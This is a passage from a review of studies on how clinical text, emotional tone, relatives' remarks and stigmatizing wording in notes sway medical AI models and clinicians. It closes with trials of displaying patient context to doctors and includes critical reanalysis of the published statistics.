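| GPT-5 | 83% | 82% | 18% | 83% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 82% | 17% | 83% | 68% |
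| Qwen-2 VL | 81% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78% | 78% | 20% | 78% | 50% |

For all four models, the image added at most one percentage point to what the text achieved alone. Under the text shift they did far worse than chance, because they kept giving the diagnosis of the patient whose text they had received. Medical training did not solve the problem, as MedGemma, Google's open medical model, fell from 76% to 28%.

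The reported negative flip rates under the text shift include 0.660 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.619 for GPT-5, 0.599 for MedGemma and 0.313 for Janus-Pro. The paper's formula divides by the number of originally correct answers, but the accuracies suggest that the rates are shares of all cases, as in 2025. Gemini's accuracy fell by 66 percentage points from 83%, so at least 66/83, or about 80%, of its correct answers became wrong. Janus-Pro's accuracy was only 66% before the shift, so its lower flip rate is not evidence that it reads X-rays well.

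Restrepo and colleagues told the model to prioritize the image and found no meaningful change, so a hospital cannot rely on such an instruction to stop text from overriding the image.

### Whether following the text is a mistake

How troubling these results are depends on what the text contained. In the 2025 study, the text was the radiologist's report on the X-ray. The 2026 study sometimes describes the text as the clinical history and sometimes as the report, but a score of 83% from text alone suggests that it often revealed the finding. Software had also derived the diagnoses used for scoring from radiology reports. A model that followed the text may therefore have been relying on the judgment of an expert who had seen the original image.

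Deferring can be sensible for a model that reads images poorly. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from the text and 67% from the image. If those errors were independent, then on ordinary cases where the two disagreed, the text would be right about 71% of the time:

(0.83 × 0.33) / (0.83 × 0.33 + 0.17 × 0.67) = 0.71

A model that had to pick one answer would do better by relying on the text. But a chest clinic orders a scan to learn something the letter's writer may not know, and would want to be told when the scan and the letter disagree. The models in these experiments could answer only yes or no, so they couldn't report a disagreement.

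Models can read images poorly even when no note competes with the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) gave models only an X-ray and a yes-or-no question about a finding. They then kept the question the same but replaced the X-ray with one from another patient, whose label for that finding was either the same or the opposite. A model that read X-rays perfectly would keep all its correct answers when the label was the same and change all of them when it was the opposite.

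| Model | Correct answers changed when the new X-ray had the same label | Correct answers changed when it had the opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26% | 48% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 24% | 54% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 14% | 15% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma used the X-ray, but for about half of the questions they had answered correctly, they gave the same answer when the X-ray showed the opposite. LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. A model can score well on ordinary accuracy tests without using the image. On a set of questions where the finding was always present, a language model that never received the images scored 91.8%, and always answering yes would have scored 100%.

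Lotfinia and colleagues also had two radiologists read the images for a balanced set of 200 cases. The radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%. All of these systems were open models, so stronger commercial ones may do better. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are also no longer their companies' newest models, and later models that read images better might depend less on text. A hospital would have to repeat the swaps on the version it uses.

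### Adding irrelevant history

An assistant connected to a patient's record may also receive old reports unrelated to the current question. To simulate this, Restrepo and colleagues had GPT-5 write up to five earlier reports for each patient, dated three to twelve months before the current chest X-ray. The reports covered a brain MRI, a CT of the abdomen and pelvis, an earlier chest X-ray, an ultrasound of the wrist and an X-ray of the knee. They were all normal if the current X-ray was abnormal, and all abnormal if it was normal. The model received these reports along with the current X-ray and its accompanying text.

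| Model | Accuracy with no earlier reports | Accuracy with five earlier reports |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 84% |
| MedGemma | 84% | 80% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 85% | 71% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 79% | 66% |

The two commercial models were barely affected, with negative flip rates that stayed below 0.03, while Janus-Pro's reached 0.21. MedGemma 1.5 lost far more accuracy than the version it replaced, so a hospital cannot assume that an update will make a model better at ignoring irrelevant text.

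Calling all of this history irrelevant is a little misleading. A knee X-ray gives no information about the lungs, but an earlier chest X-ray could matter to a doctor reading a new one, even if it should not override what the new one shows. The reports also all pointed towards the wrong answer, which would rarely happen in a real record. The experiment therefore tests models on difficult distractions, and ordinary old reports would probably do less harm.

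GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could disregard a report about a knee but not mismatched text about the chest. This suggests that they can partly distinguish relevant from irrelevant text, but give relevant text too much weight when it conflicts with the image.

### What this means for the woman with the nodule

Suppose a GP's letter describes a 9 mm nodule on a CT scan. An assistant that receives both the letter and the scan might report a nodule mainly because the letter mentions one, so the chest physician should not treat its agreement as a second opinion. If a newer scan showed that the nodule had grown to 14 mm, or if a clerk had attached another patient's scan, the assistant could still repeat the GP's measurement and sound just as certain.

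Having the assistant read the scan before the letter would help expose such a conflict, unless the model does little better than chance on the scan alone. In that case, its first reading gives the physician nothing useful to compare. The published swaps used flat X-rays and eye scans with yes-or-no questions. Finding and measuring a nodule in a three-dimensional CT scan is a different task, so it needs its own test.

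The letter is more useful for assessing the nodule than for finding it, since the radiologists in the review detected simple nodules no better with clinical information than without it. If the assistant reports the nodule's size and the cancer risk separately, a clinician can check that the brother's death has influenced only the risk.

None of these experiments isolates the emotional and social part of a note from the medical part. Ruan and colleagues used whole nursing notes. The swap studies replaced one patient's text with another's, so the diagnosis changed along with everything else, and the irrelevant history consisted entirely of radiology reports. Researchers would need counterfactual pairs that differ only in a sentence such as "She is frightened" to test whether it affects how a model reads the scan. They have run such experiments on text-only models.

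The existing results allow two predictions. Models that readily adopt a colleague's suggestion might also take the GP's description of "a rather anxious lady" as a hint that nothing is seriously wrong. Alternatively, a model that can disregard a report about a knee might also disregard her fear. That would protect its reading of the scan, but a model that treats such sentences as irrelevant might also fail to consider that she cares for her husband alone when suggesting how to arrange the biopsy.

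## How emotional tone, family remarks and judgemental wording change model recommendations

Experiments on text-only models show that recommendations can change even when the medical facts stay the same or nearly so. The change can come from how emotionally patients describe their symptoms, what friends and relatives say about those symptoms, or how respectfully clinicians write about patients. The effects differ a good deal between models, and changing the recommendation is sometimes right.

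### Emotional and hesitant wording

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of tone by rewriting patients' messages. The researchers took health questions from Reddit and messages attached to invented cancer records, and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each. The colourful version added words such as "really" and "very", and the uncertain version added "I think" or "maybe". The changes were slight. For example, "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" became "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze".

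Of the benchmark's 6,232 scenarios, only 590 are tone rewrites. The rest are original cases and versions that swap or remove the patient's gender. For each scenario, the models answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should see a clinician in person, and whether they needed a test, scan or referral. Ten physicians supplied 7,356 annotations for comparison. Three physicians read each version in the comparison, none saw two versions of the same case, and the majority answer to the original version counted as correct.

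On the original cases, 91.7% of GPT-4o's answers were correct, slightly above the physicians' average of 90.5%. Colourful wording lowered its accuracy by 10.11 percentage points. The physicians' accuracy also fell by about five points between the same two sets of messages, but part of that fall comes from the scoring, because only the physicians who read the original versions had helped to set the answers that counted as correct.

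The rewriting might also have changed the meaning of some messages enough to change the right answer. Gourabathina's team therefore repeated the analysis on only those cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same for both versions. The table shows the change in accuracy on these cases, in percentage points. The first column of figures is the paper's overall average, and the other three are averages of its detailed results.

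| Who answered | All four rewrites | Gender swapped or removed | Colourful wording | Uncertain wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −1.8 | −5.4 | −5.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −2.0 | −3.9 | −5.9 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −3.1 | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −14.9 | −13.7 | −13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −10.4 | −14.8 | −16.2 |

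The team selected cases in which the physicians' majority view held steady, so the physicians were almost certain to do well. The models' results are more informative because they reflect changes that the physicians as a group did not think the new wording called for. GPT-4o lost about three times as much accuracy from changes in tone as from changes in gender, so it seems to respond to tone in particular. However, the gender rewrites also covered exam-style cases, which the tone rewrites did not.

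Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost at least ten points with every type of change. They may be sensitive to any rewording. This possibility cannot be ruled out because the study had no rewrite that kept both tone and gender the same. MedGemma-27B's answers barely changed with tone, but its original answers had agreed with the physicians' only 74.2% of the time.

When accuracy falls, models may be recommending too much care or too little. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewording often made this worse. When a patient with stomach pain wrote less confidently about a spicy lunch, all five models added a test that the physicians thought unnecessary. But uncertain wording could also make models less cautious. A cancer patient reported a week of pain and difficulty when swallowing. In the rewrite, the patient reported "some difficulty" instead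 of "difficulty" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect of treatment. The physicians still wanted the patient to come in for tests, but four of the five models now recommended neither a visit nor a test.

These numbers come from old models. The paper dates from September 2026, but GPT-4o came out in 2024 and the newest of the five in 2025. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found a similar pattern in even older models, using medical students as the human readers. When an AI system had turned the case into a conversation or a summary, the students changed their answers more than the models did, recommending more care at home and fewer tests. This suggests that rewriting by AI can sway human readers too.

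### Friends and relatives who play down symptoms

A remark from a friend or relative may have more influence than an intensifier because it offers an interpretation of the symptoms. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of such remarks in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises patients directly, so no clinician checks the advice.

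The team wrote 60 short cases based on 30 scenarios, each with and without test results and examination findings. Three physicians decided how soon each patient needed care, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department at once. Half of the cases had one correct answer, while the rest were borderline and the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring answers. ChatGPT Health then responded to 16 versions of each case, giving 960 responses in total. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as having no insurance or transport.

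| Vignettes | Outcome | Without the remark | With the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, and needing care within two days or sooner | Advice less urgent than the correct answer | 20 of 112 (17.9%) | 15 of 112 (13.4%) |
| Borderline | Shift in the advice | 8 of 240 (3.3%) | 32 of 240 (13.3%) |

The remark made no significant difference in the clear cases. In the borderline cases it shifted the advice towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). Readers could easily take this to mean that the remark made a shift almost 12 times as likely, but shifts were only four times as common. The odds of a shift are the number of responses that shifted divided by the number that did not, and the pooled figures give a much smaller ratio:

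(32 / 208) / (8 / 232) = 4.5

The published ratio is higher because the analysis compares versions of the same vignette. When responses shift easily for some vignettes and rarely for others, that comparison gives a larger ratio than pooling all the responses.

Most of the shifts were also between two answers that the physicians had accepted. Only three of the 480 borderline responses recommended less urgent care than the physicians would allow. That limits the danger, but for 24 of the 30 borderline vignettes the choice was between going to an emergency department now and seeing a doctor within two days, and a friend's remark is a poor reason to choose the later appointment.

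Ramaswamy and colleagues told the journal's reviewers that borderline cases are probably more susceptible because the model is already uncertain about them. Forensic scientists make the same point about ambiguous fingerprints. If this holds for diagnostic assistants, a family's reassurance could, for example, change the recommendation for a small lung nodule when either a biopsy or another scan would be reasonable.

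Barriers to care had no statistically significant effect. The advice shifted in 9.6% of the borderline responses when the patient faced a barrier and in 7.1% when they did not. Like the caring role in the GP's letter, a barrier should affect the practical advice, such as how to get to the hospital, but the model's choice of an option from A to D cannot show whether it did.

Critics have focused on another result, that ChatGPT Health gave insufficiently urgent advice in 33 of 64 responses (52%) to clear emergencies. Those 64 responses came from only two scenarios, and one of them, an asthma attack, accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. The team later added four textbook emergencies, such as a stroke, and the product gave sufficiently urgent advice in all 128 responses.

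Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object to the exam-style format used to test ChatGPT Health. The prompt told the model to use only the information in the message and to choose a single letter, even if it would normally ask a question first. They tested five leading models, including GPT-5.2, and blame the format for the failures. Their objection also applies to family remarks, because in an ordinary conversation an assistant that read "my brother says it's nothing" could ask what the brother had seen, and the answer might deserve some weight.

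### Doubt, blame and maligning

Patients and relatives are not the only people whose wording reaches a model. Clinicians often put stigmatizing language into notes without meaning to, according to Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*. The team sorts it into three types. Doubt questions whether the patient is telling the truth, blame attributes a problem to the patient's own failings, and maligning degrades or stereotypes the patient. Its test cases include these pairs:

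| Type | Neutral wording | Stigmatizing wording |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" |
| Blame | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" |
| Maligning | "based on his own research, he believes he may have fibromyalgia" | "based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia" |

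Huang and colleagues wrote four neutral patient notes, one each for sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis, and fibromyalgia (widespread pain that scans and blood tests do not explain). They then replaced up to seven words, seven phrases and seven sentences with stigmatizing versions. They made 128 copies of every version, varying the patient's name, age, race and other personal details. The nine models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all much newer than the models in the tone study.

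The models chose from four possible plans. For the man with cirrhosis, the plan that only stressed the importance of taking his medicines scored 0. Adding either a hospital admission to remove excess fluid or a referral for a transplant assessment raised the score to 50, and a plan with both scored 100.

All nine models tended to recommend less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatizing language. A single stigmatizing sentence produced a statistically significant shift, and more sentences produced a larger one. Language expressing doubt had the greatest effect on treatment. The models' choices changed most for fibromyalgia and least for sickle cell disease. The wording affected those choices far more than the patient's race, gender or age did. GLM-5 was the least affected model, while Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were the most affected.

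Because the 128 copies of a note are nearly identical, the test could find a statistically significant shift that is small and would rarely matter in practice. The models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set to the minimum, which may have made them easier to sway than they would be in a typical product.

The models also completed a questionnaire designed to measure clinicians' attitudes to patients, including how much they like the patient and how likely they think the patient is to ignore advice. Scores fell for every model and condition. These answers show that the wording affects what a model writes about a patient, which would matter if it drafted a message to that patient. They are weaker evidence of bias than they appear, because a note that calls a man "noncompliant" gives the model a reason to predict that he will ignore advice, even if the word is unfair.

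Stigmatizing notes also influence clinicians, who treated patients less aggressively after reading them in earlier experiments cited by Huang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues conclude that models "inherit and exacerbate" this bias, but their experiment had no human readers, so it cannot show that models are more biased than people. The results do suggest that an assistant cannot serve as an independent check on a clinician who has read the same note, because the wording may bias both in the same direction.

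### Whether less treatment is worse treatment

The scoring treats the most intensive plan as the best one, which is doubtful for at least two of the four patients. The man with obesity has had knee pain for three months and has not tried all the treatments his doctor suggested. A model earned full marks only by ordering an MRI and referring him to a surgeon, though many doctors would wait before doing either.

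For the man with sickle cell disease, the answer that earned full marks was a dose of a strong opioid four times as large as the next-highest option. He takes opioids every day and may well need a large dose. But he is asleep, though easy to wake, and is not tolerating his oxygen mask, so a cautious doctor might start with less. A model whose score fell from 100 to 50 in response to the stigmatizing note could have chosen a reasonable plan for a bad reason.

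This problem does not remove the evidence of bias, because two notes that contain the same facts should lead to the same plan, whichever plan is best. As Huang and colleagues say, the vital signs and laboratory results were identical in each pair, but some facts about the patients' lives differed.

In the neutral note, the man with sickle cell disease has moved house and now has to push his wheelchair three blocks uphill from the bus stop, so he had difficulty getting to an appointment and could not refill a prescription. The stigmatizing note still mentions the hill, but it says that he "no-showed" and has been "poorly compliant" with the drug, without connecting either to the move. In Weiner's terms, it keeps the red flags but hides the contextual factor behind them. A model that responds differently to the two notes may be reacting to the missing explanation as well as to the stigmatizing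 language.

The fibromyalgia notes differ in a similar way. The neutral version describes a man eager to try a drug so he can exercise without too much pain. In the other version, he refuses to exercise unless he gets the drug or something else for the pain. A doctor could reasonably see these as different situations.

So the experiment probably combines two effects. Stigmatizing words may bias a model directly, and they may also replace information it needs. In an assistant that reads real notes, better training might reduce only the first effect.

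### Finding and removing judgemental wording

For each condition, Huang and colleagues tested two remedies on the model that had been most affected. Letting the model reason longer before answering reduced the shift but did not eliminate it, and it helped much less when a note contained a lot of stigmatizing language. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well than longer reasoning.

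The researchers infer that models have difficulty recognizing stigmatizing language even while it influences them. Another possible explanation is that even a perfect rewrite would have contained less information than the neutral note, because the rewriting prompt did not allow the model to add anything that was not in the original note. The model could change "no-showed" to "did not attend", but it could not restore the link between the missed appointment and the walk from the bus stop. Comparing the rewrites with the original notes, fact by fact, would help to separate the two explanations.

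Neutral rewriting can also remove patient context. The prompt's definition of maligning included social and economic details that are clinically irrelevant but might prompt assumptions about the patient. In the stigmatizing sickle cell note, the man's girlfriend is lying on the bed with her shoes on and asks for a bus token. The writer probably included the token to make the couple look bad, and the neutral version leaves it out. But the request suggests that they may not have the money to travel, which is relevant because the man has been missing appointments.

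A simple search for stigmatizing words would quickly find those Huang gives as typical, such as "claims", "insists", "refused" and "noncompliant". But it would also flag the note of a patient who had refused a treatment and did not mind the doctor writing so. It would miss doubt that depends on punctuation. In the cirrhosis note, the man skips doses because of "trouble" getting to the pharmacy, and only the quotation marks suggest that the writer does not believe him. The search would also miss "a rather anxious lady", which contains none of Huang's typical words.

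A hospital should therefore be wary of letting an assistant reword a note without saying so. The assistant could keep the original, attribute the judgement to whoever wrote it, and list the facts alongside it. In the dialysis case, it would report the missed sessions as a fact and "noncompliant" as a doctor's opinion.

### Diagnostic overshadowing and signs of coping

Diagnostic overshadowing occurs when a clinician puts a patient's symptoms down to a known psychological condition and so fails to look for another cause. For instance, a doctor might raise the antidepressant dose of a man who complains of tiredness when he is actually anaemic. The woman with the lung nodule faces a similar risk, even though the GP's letter contains no psychiatric diagnosis. A reader who takes "a rather anxious lady" to mean that she has an anxiety disorder may blame the disorder for her sleeplessness and not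 ask whether a cough or pain is keeping her awake.

A direct test of overshadowing would need pairs of cases with the same physical symptoms and a psychiatric history in only one of each pair. The fibromyalgia notes come closest among these experiments, because they describe a man with real pain, normal test results and a doctor who doubts him. Stigmatizing language also changed the models' choices most in these notes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models had few objective findings to weigh against the doctor's doubt. A complaint of sleeplessness also provides few objective findings.

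Context can also distort judgements about psychological symptoms. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could detect psychiatric disorders from transcripts of interviews with 555 adults about stressful experiences. The interviewers asked about events, emotions, coping and social support, but not directly about symptoms. The models assessed one disorder at a time, writing a short rationale and then answering yes or no. The correct answers came from a structured diagnostic interview that each person had with a trained clinician.

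GPT-4.1 Mini had the best accuracy for the three specific disorders, but this was less impressive than it sounds:

| Disorder | People who had it | GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder | 27.0% | 72% | 73.0% |
| Depression | 14.6% | 86% | 85.4% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 22.5% | 81% | 77.5% |

Zhu and colleagues then examined GPT-4.1 Mini's rationales for the cases it had missed. They counted words about symptoms, difficulty functioning, and what they call protective context, which covers coping, support from others and continuing to function well. For anxiety and PTSD, the rationales for missed cases contained more symptom words than those for cases the model had caught. The rationales for missed anxiety cases also contained more words about protective context. Across all the screening tasks, mentions of protective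 context were more closely associated with the model answering no than with whether the person actually had a disorder.

The model seems to have picked up the symptoms but given more weight to signs of coping. The study cannot establish this, because the model's written rationale may not reflect how it reached its answer. Word counts are also crude, since a search for "nightmares" could match a sentence saying that someone has none. Giving some weight to coping is legitimate, because psychiatrists consider how far symptoms disrupt a person's life when they make a diagnosis. Evidence that someone is working and sleeping normally is therefore relevant, but having kind friends is much weaker evidence that a person has no disorder.

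ChatGPT Health responded similarly to the asthma attack, in which the patient had low oxygen and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. One reply advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours because the patient could "still speak in full sentences" and the attack therefore did not appear immediately life-threatening. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' institution, notes that the product identified warning signs of respiratory failure in an asthma case but still advised waiting. In both studies, a model mentioned the danger but gave too much weight to something reassuring.

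The woman in the GP's letter looks after a husband with dementia, which should make her three weeks without sleep more worrying. She may be exhausted, and because he depends on her, she has a strong reason to keep going however ill she feels. A model could make the same mistake here by treating her caregiving as evidence that she is functioning well and that her lack of sleep is therefore not serious.

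### Which changes are warranted

An assistant that never changed its answer when the wording changed would also be a bad assistant, because some wording carries evidence. Whether a change is warranted depends on what the new words tell the reader and on which part of the output changes. Variations on the GP's letter show how small the difference can be:

| Wording in the letter | Warranted response | Unwarranted response |
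|---|---|---|
| "She has not slept for three weeks" | Suggest asking what keeps her awake | Lower the estimate of cancer risk because she sounds stressed |
| "She wakes coughing most nights" | Include the cough in the assessment of her lungs | Put the cough down to worry |
| "Her sister thinks it is only stress" | Ask what the sister has noticed | Make the appointment less urgent |
| "Her sister says she has lost a lot of weight" | Check her weight and consider seeing her sooner | Disregard it because it came from a relative |
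| "She takes medication for an anxiety disorder" | Check the medication before sedating her for a biopsy | Blame new symptoms on the disorder without investigating them |
| "A rather anxious lady" | None in the diagnosis or the urgency | Give less weight to the symptoms she reports |

The sister appears twice because her observation is evidence and her reassurance is mostly opinion. A model that ignored relatives altogether would be unaffected by the remarks in the ChatGPT Health test, but it would also miss the weight loss she observed.

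Her sleeplessness is the hardest item in the letter to judge until its cause is known, and a doctor may need to assess her mood as well as ask about her sleep. Tone could matter a little here, because if she told the GP that she "really" had not slept, a doctor might ask about it sooner. The doctor would still have no reason to choose a different plan for the nodule.

Physicians' majority opinion is a reasonable guide to such cases when only the tone changes. It is less reliable for judgemental wording, because experiments that Huang and colleagues cite suggest that such wording sways clinicians too. If a panel of chest physicians and an assistant both became less concerned after reading "a rather anxious lady", their agreement would not justify the change. A better guide is whether the phrase adds a fact about her lungs, and it does not.

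The GP may still have meant something useful by it, such as that she will need time and a clear explanation before deciding about a biopsy. That would be a good reason for the chest physician to book a longer appointment, but it would not change the estimate of her cancer risk or how soon she should be seen.

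## Whether clinicians who are shown patient context give better care

Showing clinicians a display of patient context can lead them to ask more questions and adapt more of their plans, but there is little evidence that it makes patients healthier. The most direct test is a trial published in 2022, in which Weiner and colleagues randomly assigned visits to have such a display or not. The trial covered 452 visits to 39 clinicians at primary care clinics in two Chicago academic health centres between September 2018 and March 2021.

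Before each visit, the patient answered seven questions about trouble with medicines, appointments, tests, equipment and other parts of looking after their health. A patient who answered yes could choose the reasons from a list. In the 177 visits with the display, the record software listed these answers in a box in the clinician's note at the start of the visit, together with red flags that simple rules had found in coded data, such as missed appointments, repeated emergency visits and rising blood pressure. The software could also issue alerts, some of which interrupted the clinician, to suggest non-medical help or flag a plan that looked misguided. In the other 275 visits, the system was off.

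The patients carried audio recorders, which most of them concealed. Coders, who did not know which visits had the display, listened to the recordings and read the records. About six months later, they checked the records again to see whether each red flag had improved.

| Measure | Without the display | With the display | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red flags the clinician asked about | 271 of 540 (50.2%) | 215 of 362 (59.4%) | 2.12 (1.14 to 3.93) |
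| Contextual factors the plan addressed | 255 of 509 (50.1%) | 221 of 383 (57.7%) | 2.67 (1.32 to 5.41) |
| Red flags that improved | 247 of 509 (48.5%) | 163 of 383 (42.6%) | 0.96 (0.57 to 1.63) |

The percentages are a better guide to the size of the effect than the odds ratios, which come from models that also adjust for the clinician, the patient and other details of the visit. With the display, the share of red flags that clinicians asked about was nine percentage points higher. The share of factors they addressed was about eight points higher, though they still left 42% of the factors out of their plans.

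Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues also report in *Integrating Contextual Factors into Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Contextual Error* that the gains varied with the type of red flag. Clinicians asked about uncontrolled chronic conditions in 84% of cases with the display and 61% without it. They asked about lapses in taking medicines in 58% of cases with the display and 45% without it, and about missed appointments and tests in 39% and 41%. These percentages are unadjusted and based on small numbers, but they fit the 2013 recordings, in which residents seldom asked about missed appointments.

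Clinicians knew when they had the display, so they may have tried harder in those visits. But patients in both groups filled in the questionnaire, which may have prompted some in the control group to raise their problems themselves. That would have made the display look less useful than it was.

### Why the outcome result is hard to interpret

The display was meant to help patients by showing clinicians the context so that they would change the plan. But the model behind the odds ratio of 0.96 adjusted for whether the plan addressed the contextual factor. It therefore compared patients whose plans were equally well adapted and estimated whether the display helped them in some other way.

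Invented numbers show the consequence. Suppose red flags improve in 70% of cases with an adapted plan and 40% of cases without one, and a display raises the share of adapted plans from 50% to 80%:

- Without the display: (0.50 × 70%) + (0.50 × 40%) = 55% improve
- With the display: (0.80 × 70%) + (0.20 × 40%) = 64% improve

This display would help nine more patients in every hundred. But a model that adjusted for whether the plan was adapted would give an odds ratio of 1, because the display makes no difference among patients with adapted plans or among patients without them.

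The adjusted result is therefore not evidence that better plans failed to help. The raw percentages include any benefit from better plans, but they are discouraging because red flags improved about six percentage points less often with the display. Treating every case as independent gives a rough 95% confidence interval from 12.5 points worse to 0.7 points better. The real uncertainty is greater because several cases can come from the same patient or clinician.

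The trial was also far too small to detect the benefit one would expect. In the team's 2020 study, problems improved 27 percentage points more often after adapted plans than after others. Even if adapting the plan caused that whole gap, adapting 7.6% more plans would raise the share of problems that improved by only about two points:

0.076 × 27 = 2.1

A trial would need roughly 9,000 cases in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting such a small change. This trial had 509 cases in one group and 383 in the other. It was designed to detect a much larger effect, a rise in the share of adapted plans from 50% to 75%.

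Adapted plans were again associated with better outcomes, regardless of the patient's group (odds ratio 2.13). In their final report, Weiner and colleagues suggest that the display group did no better overall because its adapted plans worked less well than those in the control group. Perhaps clinicians who work out a problem in conversation make more thorough changes than those who follow a prompt. The display may also have revealed harder problems, since coders found about 2.2 factors per visit with the display and 1.9 without it. The trial's results do not distinguish between these explanations.

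One exploratory result is more encouraging. Within the display group, red flags that had triggered an alert were much less likely than the others to have worsened at follow-up (odds ratio 0.19, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.73), but no more likely to have improved. However, the software used fixed rules to choose which red flags to show, so the ones it showed may have differed from the rest in other ways.

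### Why these results may not carry over to AI that reads notes

None of the context in the box came from free text. The project began in 2017, before LLMs could read clinical notes well, and its rules needed coded data. Coded data could show that a patient had missed appointments but rarely why, so the team asked the patients.

An AI assistant would supply a different kind of information from the trial's questionnaire. Patients gave current answers themselves, nearly all with a research assistant's help, and knew that their clinician might see those answers. A sentence in a note may be years old and record someone else's impression, and the assistant may misread it or leave out the important part. The questionnaire also dealt mainly with practical obstacles to care, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of showing a clinician that a patient is frightened.

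These differences suggest that an AI display might work less well. But a GP chose to write in the referral letter that the woman with the lung nodule cares alone for her husband, and a specialist might take a colleague's sentence more seriously than a ticked box.

Specialists may also respond differently from the primary care clinicians in the trial. The Dutch specialists in *On paper it was a surgical success* broadly agreed that patient context matters, but they found it hard to ask about red flags and to distinguish a patient's circumstances from the patient's preferences.

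### Spoken and written red flags

Clinicians in the 2022 trial were much less likely to ask about a red flag from the questionnaire than about one the patient mentioned aloud (odds ratio 0.15, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.30). Weiner and colleagues conclude that physicians pay less attention to context on a screen than to context they hear from the patient.

That conclusion is plausible, but the odds ratio exaggerates the difference. The analysis covered both groups, and clinicians in the control group never saw the questionnaire answers, so they could hardly ask about them. A clinician who has read the reason for a problem also has less need to ask. Patients probably mention aloud the difficulties that trouble them most.

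An earlier trial provides better evidence that clinicians overlook written context. Weaver, Binns-Calvey and colleagues (2019), in *Alerting Doctors About Patient Life Challenges*, enrolled 272 patients of 20 clinicians at two VA hospitals. Half the patients used a tablet to answer six questions about problems with their care and the reasons for those problems, then took a one-page printout into the appointment. The other half watched videos about diet and exercise. All the patients carried a concealed recorder.

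The odds that clinicians asked about a red flag were about 1.5 times as high when patients brought the printout (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.22), but clinicians were no more likely to adapt the plan (odds ratio 0.80, 0.44 to 1.46). Many clinicians did not seem to look at the page, judging from the recordings and what patients told the researchers. Halfway through the trial, the researchers began asking patients to say aloud what they had marked, but this made no measurable difference.

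Weaver and colleagues suggest that clinicians may not know how to address a patient's circumstances, or may think it isn't their job. Unfamiliarity with the idea is a less likely explanation, because Weiner had given talks about it to nearly all of them.

The two trials had different patients and clinicians, so comparing them cannot show why plans changed in one and not in the other. How the information was presented may have mattered, because the 2022 box appeared inside the note where the clinician was working, while the clinician could put the printout aside.

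Patients in the 2019 trial also raised different problems in writing than in conversation, so a clinician who relied on either source alone would miss many of them. Patients with the tablet reported 32 cases of repeated emergency visits, while patients in the control group mentioned only one during their appointments. But difficulties with medicines were reported 14 times on the tablet and 41 times in conversation.

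### Feedback after the visit

If clinicians have the information but do not use it, training them may help more than another display. In the 2020 VA programme, Weiner and colleagues gave clinicians regular feedback on recorded visits. A colleague led a monthly discussion of anonymized cases, and a weekly email described one case. In one case, a patient's diabetes had worsened because someone had twice stolen the patient's medicines from the entrance to their home. The clinician asked what was wrong and arranged for the patient to collect the medicines from the hospital pharmacy, and the patient's blood sugar later fell.

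The resulting five-point rise in the share of factors addressed was smaller than the gain in the display trial, but it started from a higher level. The programme cost $337,242. Weiner and colleagues estimate that it prevented 987 hospitalizations and saved $25.2 million, or about $25,500 per hospitalization.

These savings are very uncertain. The published range is $23.9 million to $26.6 million, but the underlying analysis puts the reduction in the hospitalization rate anywhere from 2% to 12%. The estimate also covers all the participating clinicians' patients, most of whom never recorded a visit, and attributes the whole fall in hospitalizations to the programme. Still, even a small fraction of the savings would have paid for the programme.

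Feedback may not work in every setting. *Covert audio recording of the clinical encounter to identify learning needs* reports on 51 visits to trainee paediatricians in 2024. The trainees asked about only six of 50 red flags and did not improve significantly after feedback, although only 13 of the visits took place after it.

A hospital could use both a display and feedback, as Weaver and colleagues recommend, because they address different problems. The display reminds a clinician of one patient's circumstances, and the feedback shows clinicians how often they act on such reminders and what happens when they do.

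### Telling clinicians that a patient is distressed

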